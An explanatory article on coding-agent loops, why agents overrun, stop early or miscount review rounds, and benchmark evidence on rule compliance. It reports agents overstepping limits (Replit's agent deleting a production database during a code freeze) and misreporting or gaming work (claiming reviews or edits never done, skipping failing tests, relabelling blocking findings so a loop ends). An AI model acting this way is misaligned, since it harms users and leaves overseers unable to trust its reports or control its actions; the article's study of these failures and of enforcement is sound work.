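# How coding agents break stopping rules, and how to enforce them

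## How a coding agent's loop runs and what tells it to stop

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code repository and runs commands in it over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. These agents work in loops in which they change some code, run the tests, read the output and change the code again. Users often want to limit how long this continues, so they add a procedural rule such as "review at most five times". Agents often break these rules by continuing past the limit, stopping before it or losing count. Much of the reason is how the loop is built, and above all which part of it determines when the work is finished.

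### The loop, step by step

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including running the model's commands, returning the results and calling the model again. Claude Code is one such harness. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it provides the tools and manages the text that the model receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model can reply with a tool call, which is a structured request to run something such as a shell command, or with an ordinary message to the user. If it makes a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to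 the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, and then control returns to the user. A turn runs from the user's request to that final message and can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model asks for a run of the test suite, which shows three failures. It then asks to read the source file and its test file. Next it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply is a sentence of plain text reporting the fix, and there the loop ends. (Anthropic uses "turn" for each single round trip between model and tools, so the example has four turns by its count and one by Bolin's. The wider sense is the more useful one for stopping rules, and "round trip" will do for the narrower.)

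### Who decides that the work is over

In that example, the loop ended because the fourth reply contained no tool call. The harness never checked that the bug was gone, so it would have ended the turn even if the model had written the same sentence while tests were still failing.

GitHub's documentation for its command-line agent describes two signals. The agent emits one automatically whenever the loop ends, and the other when the model declares the task complete. The second is "best-effort", since the model may write a final answer without sending the completion signal. GitHub adds that the harness makes no hidden model calls to check for completion.

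*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses, and found that in thirteen the signal to continue or stop comes from the model. Six of these, the largest group, stop when the model makes no tool call. Others look for a fixed phrase in the model's text or give the model a special tool that only ends the run. In three frameworks ordinary code makes the decision, and for the last the documentation was unclear. Wang, Wang and Wu picked the seventeen for coverage, so the count is not a reliable estimate of the exact share among all frameworks, but it shows that leaving the decision to the model is routine.

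They also read the source code of five deployed products, including OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. When the model in OpenHands replies with text and no tool call, the harness sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. If the model does this halfway through a task, the run is therefore still recorded as a success. The code has a separate status for stuck runs, which other parts of the program use.

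So the default stopping test is the model's own judgement that nothing remains to do, and that judgement is unreliable. In one run that Wang and colleagues report, the task was to restore a customer's mobile connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The model declared the task done when the connection was at 27.5, and the run ended. They also measured agents more broadly on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which the state of the environment shows how far each task has got. They told the agents to end every message with a tag naming the current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag 87 to 89 per cent of the time once a task was complete, but only 6 to 12 per cent of the time in the middle of one, where most wrong tags named a stage the task had already left. The much newer GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite weakness. After the researchers removed a formatting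 wrapper, all its mid-task tags were right, but only 48 per cent were right at completion, and every error there described finished work as unfinished. These tasks were phone support rather than programming, and a wrong tag is less serious than stopping at the wrong time, but a model that decides for itself when to stop must make much the same judgement.

### What the model can see

The model keeps nothing between calls, so it chooses each step using only the text that the harness sends it. That text has to fit in the context window, whose fixed limit Bolin gives as the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) for one call, input and output together. File contents and command output take up most of the window and pile up as the session goes on, while user requests take up very little.

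When the text approaches the limit, the harness replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. Codex and Claude Code both do this automatically above a set threshold. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what the summary is meant to keep, including the user's requests, the files examined, the errors and their fixes, and the pending tasks. Full command outputs and intermediate reasoning are dropped. Anthropic also warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

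For this reason, Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. This file keeps standing instructions in the repository, and the harness loads it into the session. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md at the project root from disk and adds it back to the model's context. It reloads a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory only when the agent next opens a file there.

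This preserves the exact wording of a rule such as "Review at most five times", but the fact that three reviews have already taken place is kept only if it is in the summary or the agent wrote it down.

### Where a rule can live

A stopping rule can sit in four places, and the choice settles what applies it.

| Place | What applies the rule | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The model | Survives only as far as the summary preserves it |
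| Context file at the project root | The model | Returns in full from disk |
| Harness setting | The harness | Unaffected |
| External script | Ordinary code outside the model | Unaffected |

The most important difference is between the second row and the third. Anthropic's guide to context files describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness delivers the file as one more message, which the model reads and tries to follow, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee strict compliance. Settings are enforced regardless of what the model decides. Moving a rule from the prompt to CLAUDE.md makes it more durable, but it is still advisory.

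Harness settings have a different weakness: they count the wrong thing. Anthropic's kit for building agents on top of Claude Code lets a developer limit the number of round trips or the money spent, but sets neither limit by default. A limit of two round trips would have stopped the test-fixing example just before the edit. But a code review with its fixes may take three round trips or forty, so no round-trip limit can stand in for "five reviews", let alone "two clean ones in a row". Anthropic is also inconsistent about what counts as a round trip. In one version of its page it counts only those that use tools, while in another it tells developers to add one for the closing message.

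An external script can count anything its author chooses. It may be a controller, which is ordinary code that counts the rounds and makes a fresh model call for each one. Alternatively, it may be a stop hook, which the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn and which can send the agent back to work. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide for practitioners, also lists an intermediate option in which a separate model call, called an evaluator, judges whether the stopping condition holds.

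### Kinds of stopping condition

A rule about reviews applies to a larger loop than the one in the harness. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the inner cycle of model and tools, which exists whether or not anyone designs it, from an outer loop that a person may specify around it, with a goal, a check and a stopping rule. If the outer loop exists only as a sentence in a prompt, it has to run inside the inner cycle. The harness then handles all the reviews as one long turn full of tool calls and doesn't track where one review ends and the next begins.

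The outer loop can have a few kinds of stopping condition. The simplest ends the loop when the goal is met, such as when the tests pass. An early-stop rule ends it before the maximum number of rounds if there is some sign that the work is good enough. Macedo recommends using a streak of successes as that sign, because a single pass may be luck. A no-progress condition ends the loop when several rounds in a row bring no improvement. A cap ends it at a fixed limit on rounds, turns, time or money.

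Macedo is wary of arbitrary round limits and prefers that a loop end when it reaches its goal, stagnates or exhausts its budget. This is sound advice for how a loop should normally end, but the loop still needs a cap because every other condition may never be met. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how an agent keeps triggering model calls and tool calls without end when no effective bound covers the cycle.

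A cap on rounds is more reliable when code enforces it than when a prompt states it. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) combines an early-stop rule with a cap of T_max rounds and proves that the loop halts within T_max rounds whatever text the model produces. The proof requires only that the round counter t rises by exactly one each round and that the loop ends whenever t ≥ T_max, regardless of any other signal. A program can easily ensure both. If the cap is only a sentence in a prompt, the model has to count the rounds and stop itself, and it may fail to do either.

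Recording which condition ended the loop also matters. Macedo asks for named end states, such as success, blocked, stalled and exhausted, and says an exhausted budget must never be reported as success. He classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 74 per cent named their end states. Anthropic's kit makes a similar distinction by returning an error code and no final answer when a run hits its limit.

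### The five-round review

One example combines an early-stop rule with a cap and is simple enough to check by hand:

> Review the change, fix what the review finds and review again, for at most five rounds. Stop early once two reviews in a row report no blocking finding.

A blocking finding is one that the agent must fix before the change can merge into the main code. A clean review reports no blocking findings. The loop must end after two clean reviews in a row or after five rounds, whichever comes first.

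Suppose the reviews report 3, 1, 0 and 0 blocking findings.

| Round | Blocking findings | Clean reviews in a row | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Fix and review again |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Fix and review again |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Review again |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | Stop |

The loop must end after round four. A fifth review would be an overrun, which means the agent continues after the stopping condition holds. The cap allows five rounds, but the early-stop rule has already applied. Stopping after round three would be a premature stop, because the condition does not yet hold. The rule requires another review even though round three left nothing to fix and the code may not have changed. A model's review can miss things, and a second clean review makes a lucky pass less likely.

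To obey the stopping rule, the agent must track three things. The first is the round number, which the harness does not supply. The agent must either keep a written tally or count the rounds in the transcript, where each round may contain thousands of tokens of file contents and test output.

The current run of clean reviews is easy to confuse with the total number of clean reviews. If five rounds of review find 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0 blocking problems, there are two clean reviews by the end of round four, but the problem found in round three resets the run. The run is therefore only one after round four and reaches two in round five, when the loop should stop. An agent that counts clean reviews without resetting the count stops one round too soon.

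The agent also needs a fixed definition of "blocking", because the rule's count depends on that judgement. Macedo ranks ways of verifying work on five levels, with exit codes and assertions on the first and a model's opinion on the fourth, and warns against treating the fourth as the first. Whether a missing check for empty input blocks a merge is a matter of opinion unless someone has written down the standard. If the agent calls the missing check blocking in round three and minor in round four, the run of clean reviews changes although the code has not, and the loop ends at the wrong point even if the agent counts correctly.

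## The ways agents break a stopping rule

The five-round review can end at the wrong point because the definition of "blocking" shifts. The agent can also run one round too many, stop a round early, report a review it never ran, lose count or keep making the same fix. Some of these failures leave a record that looks just like compliance. Users can also easily mistake it for disobedience when the agent follows the rule exactly but the reviews never come back clean.

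### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of such failures. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, several of them devoted to coding tools. A language model identified 4,367 posts, under 3 per cent of the total, in which a user described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. Some posts described more than one failure, so the researchers counted 6,623 failures in all and sorted them into 23 categories. Five of these categories relate to stopping rules.

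| Category | What the user reported | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | The agent kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | It departed from the agreed course | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | It reported actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Premature termination | It stopped before the task was complete | 4.5% |

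The 13.0 per cent is a share of the failures that users reported, and amounts to 863 of them. It can't tell us how often agents ignore instructions, because nobody knows how many tasks lie behind the posts. People also tend to post about whatever annoyed them most. The instructions could be about anything, and the study has no separate category for stopping rules. On a sample that two researchers labelled by hand, the language model was right about 95 per cent of the time when it flagged a failure, but it missed roughly a third of the failures.

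Mittal and colleagues checked whether the Reddit figures match what people experience. They showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the categories and said whether they had experienced those failures. The survey ranking had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages in the table are a better guide to which failures users report than to how often they happen. Idle execution was common by both measures, as 11 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it.

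Over the eighteen months, ignored instructions, departures from the plan and two smaller planning categories together fell from 31 to 21 per cent of monthly reports, while the share of complaints about stopping and wasted resources rose. The researchers suggest that models now follow instructions better and that users therefore give them longer jobs. That may be right, but a fall in one group raises the other groups' shares even if their number of reports stays the same.

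### One review too many

In the example, where the reviews produce 3, 1, 0 and 0 blocking findings, an agent that runs a fifth review "for thoroughness" has overrun the stopping rule. The extra review looks harmless because it is just another look at the code.

If the fifth review finds a problem, the agent edits the code again but cannot run a sixth review to check the edit, because it has reached the cap. The user receives code that has not passed any review, although the version at the end of round four had passed two.

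Extra passes can damage code that was already right. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave models programming tasks as three successive instructions and tested whether the final code was both correct and secure. They added security advice either to every instruction or only to the last. Three OpenAI models did slightly better when they saw the advice only at the end. For o4-mini, the success rate was 35.5 per cent with the advice given once and 32.3 per cent with it repeated. DeepSeek-V3 did better with the repeated advice.

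In one of the o4-mini runs, the model began with a correct list of safe hashing algorithms. When the same advice was repeated, it rewrote the working code to load algorithms by name. The final version included a name that wasn't in the library, so the program crashed. Each instruction also added new work, so the run didn't test only how the model reviews finished code. Still, it shows that repeating advice can lead a model to change code that was already correct.

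*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a hint of the same problem on twenty long programming tasks. Agents saw their test results after each attempt and could try up to three times. They met more of the new requirements with each attempt. But between the second and third attempts, the share of tasks in which all the existing functions still worked fell by five percentage points with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and rose by five with GPT-5.3-Codex. Five points is one task in twenty, too little to establish a trend in either direction.

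### Stopping too soon

The opposite mistake is to stop after round three. The third review finds nothing to fix, so the agent writes its closing message without running the fourth.

When Rawal and colleagues tested OpenHands on their benchmark, a script played the user and gave the agent three instructions, one at a time. The conversation often ended after only one or two of them. This broke no rule, because nobody had told the agent to stay for all three. The researchers then wrote a prompt that said there would be three steps and told the agent to finish one, save the file and ask for the next. Most runs then reached the end, but a few still stopped early despite the instruction.

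Only those few runs count as violations. The researchers don't report how many there were, so neither version has a published failure rate. They also reran the incomplete conversations until they had code from all three steps. This was reasonable for a benchmark of code security, but it means the scores leave out a failure that an ordinary user of the agent would run into.

A clearer case of giving up early comes from code optimisation. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025), a model suggested ways to restructure a program's loops to make it run faster. A compiler checked whether each suggestion preserved the program's behaviour, timed the result and returned feedback to the model. The main experiments allowed thirty rounds, but the model could end a run sooner with a special command if it found no promising changes left to try.

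The agent often used its quit command too early, either after a large speedup or after a string of failures. When it tried to quit, the researchers could tell it to continue. Across 150 benchmark programs, with forty runs of each, they had to keep it going past its fifth attempt to quit before the results matched those of the full thirty rounds. A typical program ran 1.41 times as fast as the original after one round, 2.15 times after ten and 2.66 times after thirty.

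The model in these experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old, and the prompt let it use its own judgement, so it broke no rule here either. But both of its reasons for quitting have a counterpart in the review loop. A large speedup resembles the first clean review, a good result that the agent takes as final. A string of failures resembles several rounds in which the same finding persists. Merouani and colleagues attribute quitting after a large speedup to caution about spoiling a good result, and quitting after a string of failures to getting stuck, though they didn't test either explanation.

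Pushing an agent to continue works only up to a point. After the fifth attempt, the model tended to quit again after about one more unsuccessful round. In 2 per cent of cases, it kept trying to end the conversation until the maximum length was reached. A system that overrides premature stops therefore also needs a cap on how often it does so, or it will run rounds in which the agent only asks to stop.

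Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated premature stops among the less serious failures, at 2.35 out of 5. The low rating makes sense for a half-finished feature, which the user can see and ask the agent to complete. But a missing second review is harder to spot because the code looks the same with or without it.

### Records that don't match the work

An agent can also apply the rule correctly to false information. The simplest example is a review that never took place. After round three comes back clean, the agent writes that a fourth review also found nothing, then stops. Its final report lists four reviews, the last two clean, just as it would if the fourth had happened.

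False reports of this kind make up the 10.3 per cent in the table. In one, an agent claimed to have finished an update across fifteen files, but the user later discovered that it hadn't updated one of them. The survey participants expected such misreporting to be serious and hard to notice, and a review loop makes it even harder to notice. When an agent claims to have run the tests, a user can check the harness's log for the command and its output. But a model can review code that is already in its context window without calling any tool. The whole review may then be one paragraph saying that the code is fine, and a user can't tell from the log whether the model examined the change again.

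A subtler way to break the rule is to relabel a blocking problem as minor. Suppose the rule requires two clean reviews in a row, and the first four reviews find 3, 1, 1 and 0 blocking problems. Only the fourth was clean, so the agent must run a fifth. If it files the third review's problem under "minor", the record becomes 3, 1, 0 and 0. The loop then appears to have ended at the right moment, and a bug that should have blocked the merge goes into the main code. The agent both reviews the code and has to fix the problems it finds, so relabelling is the easiest way to finish.

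The closest complaints in the Reddit posts concern agents that grade their own work too generously (0.5 per cent of failures) and agents that pass a check while missing its purpose (1.9 per cent). In one of the latter, a user asked the agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. A skipped test is visible in the code, but a changed label shows up only if someone compares one review with the next. Even then, the change may be justified, because a second look sometimes shows that a finding was wrong. An agent can also prolong the loop by labelling trivial remarks as blocking.

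In the last of these failures, an honest agent with good judgement loses count of the rounds. Suppose the harness compacts the session after round three of the original example, and the summary records that the agent has fixed all findings so far but omits the round number. The agent still has the rule from its context file, so it starts counting again from one. If the next two reviews are clean, it stops after what it calls round two, which is actually round five, one more than the rule allows. If the reviews keep finding problems, it can run five more rounds, eight in all, and then report in good faith that it kept to the limit. An agent that guesses too high a number will instead stop too soon.

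Feng and colleagues saw agents forget earlier constraints during long runs, though they don't say whether compaction was responsible.

### The same fix again and again

Sometimes the agent patches the same problem after every review, in much the same way each time, without fixing it. It can also alternate between adding and undoing a change. For example, it adds a check for empty input in round one, removes it in round two because the review lists it as redundant, and puts it back in round three.

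Neither pattern breaks the five-round rule as long as the agent stops after round five, although the later rounds achieve nothing. The agent breaks the rule when it treats the repetitions as one unfinished round, because an agent that is always "still working on round two" never reaches the cap.

Feng and colleagues read fifty failed runs by hand, most of them from Codex and Claude Code. Often the agent hit an error, made a superficial patch, reran the same command and got the same error, repeating this until it ran out of steps. The researchers concluded that the agent didn't recognise that its plan was wrong. They also saw agents blame the code for faults in its environment, which no edit to the code could have fixed.

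The study doesn't report how many of the fifty runs contained such a loop, and all fifty were failed attempts at very hard tasks. The average task takes an expert more than 1,000 minutes, and the best agents in the study completed 16.7 per cent of them. Loops may well be rarer in everyday work. In these runs, the step limit ended the loop.

A cap limits how long a loop like this runs but doesn't fix its cause. Rawal and colleagues also tested Aider, a coding agent that gives the model three tries to get an edit accepted. In one edit format, the model must exactly quote the lines it wants to replace. Gemini 2.5 Flash frequently used up all three tries without producing a valid edit. Even many more tries might not have helped much, but letting the model rewrite the whole file raised its rate of correct and secure code from 7.0 to 31.7 per cent on tasks that added functionality step by step.

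Something other than the model can also cause an endless loop. One user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported that the agent's output included 64 apologies and 294 attempts to stop itself. If that account is accurate, something else kept calling the model after it had tried to stop, so a clearer instruction would not have helped.

### Obeying the rule without converging

Suppose five reviews report 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 blocking findings, all of them new. The agent fixes each one and stops after round five, as the cap requires, so it has followed every part of the rule. The problem is in the reviews, because a reviewer that looks hard enough at a large change can nearly always find something to object to. To the user, though, it can look as if the agent wouldn't stop finding work for itself.

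A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Assume that the code needs no further changes, but that each review still reports a blocking finding with probability p, independently of the others. Let a(n) be the probability that n reviews go by without two clean ones in a row. Then a(0) = a(1) = 1, and for larger n

a(n) = p · a(n−1) + (1−p) · p · a(n−2).

The first term covers the sequences whose last review reports a finding. The second covers those that end with a clean review straight after one with a finding. For five rounds this gives:

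| Chance that a review raises a needless blocking finding | Chance of reaching the cap without two clean reviews in a row |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 73% |

Real reviews aren't independent, and each fix changes the code the next review sees. Even so, a reviewer that raises a false alarm half the time will often use all five rounds on code that was ready at the start. Without a cap, that reviewer would need six reviews on average to get two clean ones in a row, and a stricter reviewer could need dozens.

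Comparing the findings from one round to the next usually shows what has gone wrong. If the same finding keeps returning, the agent is failing to fix it. New findings in lines the agent has just edited suggest its repairs are creating bugs. If new findings appear in code that hasn't changed since the last review, either the earlier review missed them or the reviewer's standard has changed. Telling the agent more firmly to obey the stopping rule doesn't solve any of these problems.

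Some users limit the reviews themselves. After an agent kept expanding its task, one participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues began setting explicit time and iteration limits and requiring approval before "another costly review cycle".

### Two incidents

The best-known case of an agent ignoring an order to hold back shows how much damage an advisory rule can fail to prevent, although the case didn't involve counting reviews.

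In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live records, during a code freeze. A code freeze is a simple stopping rule that forbids any changes until someone lifts it, so the deletion was an overrun. Lemkin was able to recover the data, although the agent had falsely told him that he couldn't. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

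The cause remains unclear. The agent wrote that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated the word. But a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text, which is weak evidence of what led to the action. Replit's remedy doesn't depend on the cause, because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent had access to the live database the whole time.

The second incident took place at OpenAI, during a limited internal trial of a model trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring that covers whole runs and gave users more control before it restored limited access.

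OpenAI links this behaviour to persistence, which helps the model with difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. This could happen in two ways. A persistent model might have the same small chance of breaking a rule at every step but take more steps. At one chance in a thousand per step, a run of a thousand steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. Alternatively, training a model to keep going might make it more willing to disregard an instruction that blocks its progress. Shorter runs would reduce the risk in both cases, but the model itself would have become less obedient only in the second.

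## How reliably agents follow written rules over a long session

Benchmarks can measure how often agents break rules, unlike the Reddit complaints, because the researchers choose the rules and check each one. Several such benchmarks for coding agents appeared in 2026. Their rules cover things like file names, backups and test runs, but not when to end a review loop. They are still relevant because a stopping rule is also a written instruction that the agent has to apply late in a session, and these studies show how often agents fail to do that.

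### Thirteen rules at a time

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 100 software projects to build, each over five to ten turns and about seven on average. The first message asked for a bare skeleton, and each later one added or changed a feature. A context file, which the researchers call a policy file, contained up to eight rules for the whole project. Each message could also add or replace up to two rules. One rule required exactly four comment lines in every code file, and another required a backup of each file before the agent changed it. A rule stayed in force until a later message replaced it, so the list grew. An average turn had about 13 rules.

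Scripts checked the simple rules. A second coding agent checked the others by inspecting the finished work and a record of the first agent's actions. On a sample of 400 checks, these verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran eleven models in Claude Code. For five of them, the table shows the share of rules the agent met and the share of turns in which it met every rule.

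| Model | Rules met, all turns | Rules met, turns 1–2 → 9–10 | Every rule met, all turns | Every rule met, turns 1–2 → 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 85.8% → 76.1% | 12.7% | 27.6% → 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 82.4% → 76.2% | 8.7% | 19.0% → 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7% | 79.6% → 67.7% | 6.4% | 14.5% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 81.6% → 58.2% | 11.1% | 28.1% → 0% |
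| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.6% | 68.3% → 50.5% | 1.1% | 4.0% → 0% |

GLM-5.2 did best on both overall scores, but several of the researchers work for its developer, Zhipu AI, so the ranking deserves some caution. All eleven models followed fewer rules in the last turns than in the first, so the decline doesn't depend on the ranking. None of the eleven comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so current agents may score higher.

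Following the rules was harder than building the software. Claude Opus 4.6 met every functional requirement in 37 per cent of its finished projects, which had about sixteen requirements each. A user who only tried the finished program would therefore miss most of the broken rules.

### Why 80 per cent per rule is so little

Most of the gap between 80.4 and 12.7 per cent is arithmetic. If an agent keeps each rule with probability q, and its failures are independent of each other, it keeps all n rules with probability qⁿ. For GLM-5.2 and thirteen rules this gives

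0.804¹³ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent. To keep all thirteen rules in nine turns out of ten, the agent would have to keep each one 99.2 per cent of the time.

The measured 12.7 per cent is about twice what the formula predicts, partly because some turns are easier than others. A first turn has at most ten rules, and an agent that keeps each of them 85.8 per cent of the time will keep all ten in 22 per cent of cases. Averaging easy turns like this with hard ones gives a higher figure than assuming thirteen rules at 80.4 per cent for every turn. Failures can also cluster, so that an agent breaks several rules in one turn and none in another.

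*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier clustering. The benchmark has 217 coding tasks with about 33 checks each, drawn from everything that instructs the agent, including the user's request, the repository's policy files and the harness's own prompts. Eight models from late 2025 passed between 80 and 86 per cent of the checks, but passed every check in only 10 to 28 per cent of tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6 per cent of checks, and passed every check in 28.1 per cent of tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed every check in less than 1 per cent of tasks. Some checks apply only if the agent does a certain thing, but even with twenty checks per task the prediction would be only about 4 per cent. So the failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

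The same arithmetic exaggerates the decline over a session. If GLM-5.2 had kept meeting 85.8 per cent of its rules to the end, it would have met all twenty rules then in force in only about 5 per cent of turns, just because there were more to break. The share of individual rules met is a better measure of whether the agent became less reliable. That share fell by about 10 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These declines are real, but much smaller than a fall from 28 per cent to nothing.

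A stopping rule multiplies chances of error in the same way, even when it is the only rule. The five-round review calls for three judgements a round (on the round number, the findings and the run of clean reviews), or twelve if the loop should end after round four. An agent that got each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get all twelve right in only 54 per cent of loops. (Not every mistake would change the outcome. A wrong round number does no harm if two clean reviews end the loop before the cap.)

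### Which rules fail

Wen and colleagues found that agents almost always saved files in the right place and with the right character encoding. They did much worse at coordinating several steps, keeping a style consistent across the whole project and matching exact quantities.

Two of these weak points, orchestration and exact quantities, matter for a review loop. The researchers use "orchestration" for rules about the order and coordination of the agent's actions, such as the five-round review. The review also depends on two exact quantities, though the comparison is loose because the quantities in the benchmark are mostly properties of files, such as the number of lines. An agent can count lines with a command, but it can count its own review rounds that way only if it has kept a written tally. But counting to five is easier than keeping every file between 200 and 500 lines.

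Compliance also depended on where a rule was written. Agents kept following rules from the policy file fairly well as the turns went by, but their compliance with rules from user messages fell more steeply. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the policy file never changed, while the messages sometimes replaced earlier rules. The researchers therefore took thirty projects and moved the policy file's rules into either the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model) or the first user message. Agents usually followed the rules best when those rules stayed in the policy file. The sample is small, but the result supports Anthropic's advice to keep lasting rules in a context file.

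But agents don't always follow the file when another instruction contradicts it. Ding and colleagues built a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one deliberate contradiction between two sources of instructions. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, the models followed the user in 67 to 96 per cent of cases. An agent may therefore follow a five-round cap in CLAUDE.md reliably over a long session, yet abandon it as soon as the user writes "keep going until it's perfect".

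Rules that replaced earlier ones were harder to follow than entirely new ones. For example, a user might first ask for one clean review and later decide that two in a row are safer. The agent then has to disregard the old rule, which is still in the transcript. Wen and colleagues think the old rule interferes with the new one. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by deleting the old rule from the transcript and measuring again.

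### Rules in real projects

Researchers wrote the rules in both of these benchmarks, and some are so odd that no real team would use them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that developers wrote for their own projects. It covers 621 versions of context files from public GitHub repositories and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. For each instruction that could be checked against a commit, a language model wrote a script to test whether the agent had complied.

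Of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked against at least one relevant commit, agents followed 54.4 per cent in every such commit, 37.3 per cent in none, and 8.3 per cent in some but not all.

On this evidence, an agent either consistently follows a given rule or consistently breaks it, so an average such as "60 per cent compliance" describes hardly any individual rule. This would also help explain the clustering in OctoBench, since a task that contains a rule the agent never follows can't have a perfect record. Someone with a stopping rule may therefore learn a good deal about whether the agent follows it from a few trial runs, but will learn much less from how well the agent follows the other rules in the file.

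The split is probably less sharp than it looks, though. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and 540 had just one, so their score could only be 0 or 100 per cent. When the researchers kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86 per cent still fell at one extreme or the other, so small samples don't fully explain the split.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found 27 that didn't test what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as the rule itself. If a file illustrates a naming convention with one name, for instance, the script may accept only that name and fail nearly every commit. Many scripts were instead too lenient and reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. The researchers filtered out commits that touched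 no relevant type of file, but some irrelevant commits may have got through. Overly strict and overly lenient scripts can both exaggerate the split between rules that are never followed and rules that are always followed.

The category closest to a stopping rule is "development process", which covers conventions for workflow and collaboration. Agents complied with these instructions only 34.0 per cent of the time on average, with a median of zero, significantly less than for three other categories. But the category had only fifty instructions. Requiring at least three relevant commits per instruction left just fourteen, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Average compliance for those fourteen was even lower, at 25.0 per cent, so the gap may well be real, but the sample is too small to establish it.

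The researchers didn't write scripts to check most instructions about procedure, because a commit doesn't show whether the agent followed them. If a context file includes an instruction to run the linter (a program that checks code for common errors) before committing, the code may look the same whether or not the agent ran it. Of the 767 clear and feasible instructions about building and running software that the researchers started with, only 189 left something in the files that a script could check. "Stop after two clean reviews in a row" has the same problem, because a commit doesn't show how many reviews came before it.

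Checking such rules requires a record of what the agent does while it works. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) kept such records for 500 bug-fixing tasks from twelve open-source projects. They turned the projects' contributor guidelines into 823 rules and wrote a small program to check each one. Human reviewers accepted 87 per cent of a sample of these programs, a better result than Voria and colleagues had with theirs. Four recent models, each tested in two harnesses, fixed the bug in roughly 75 to 94 per cent of runs but broke 43.1 per cent of the rules that applied.

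Even in runs that fixed the bug, half of the violations happened during the work and couldn't be seen in the submitted change. One example is committing the code without first running the test suite.

### Rules that ask an agent to hold back

Agents may treat a rule that adds a task, such as running a test suite, very differently from a stopping rule, which tells them to leave something undone. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) compared the two kinds of rule in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, using the rules that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Some of these rules add a step, such as running certain checks or disclosing the use of AI. Others require restraint, either by banning AI contributions or by reserving a step for a human.

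The researchers gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 repositories. In the first condition, the agent had to find the project's rules itself. In another, the researchers copied the relevant rule word for word into a file that the harness loads at the start. To test feedback, they told each agent that had broken the rule in the first condition which clause it had violated and gave it one chance to fix the violation. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

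| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in the context file | After one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Don't contribute AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents with disclosure but did almost nothing for the required checks. Feedback worked far better for both. The agents had ignored the same words in a file that they acted on when the words arrived as a correction. (This feedback named the exact clause every time, so it shows what a perfect checker could achieve. A real one would make mistakes.)

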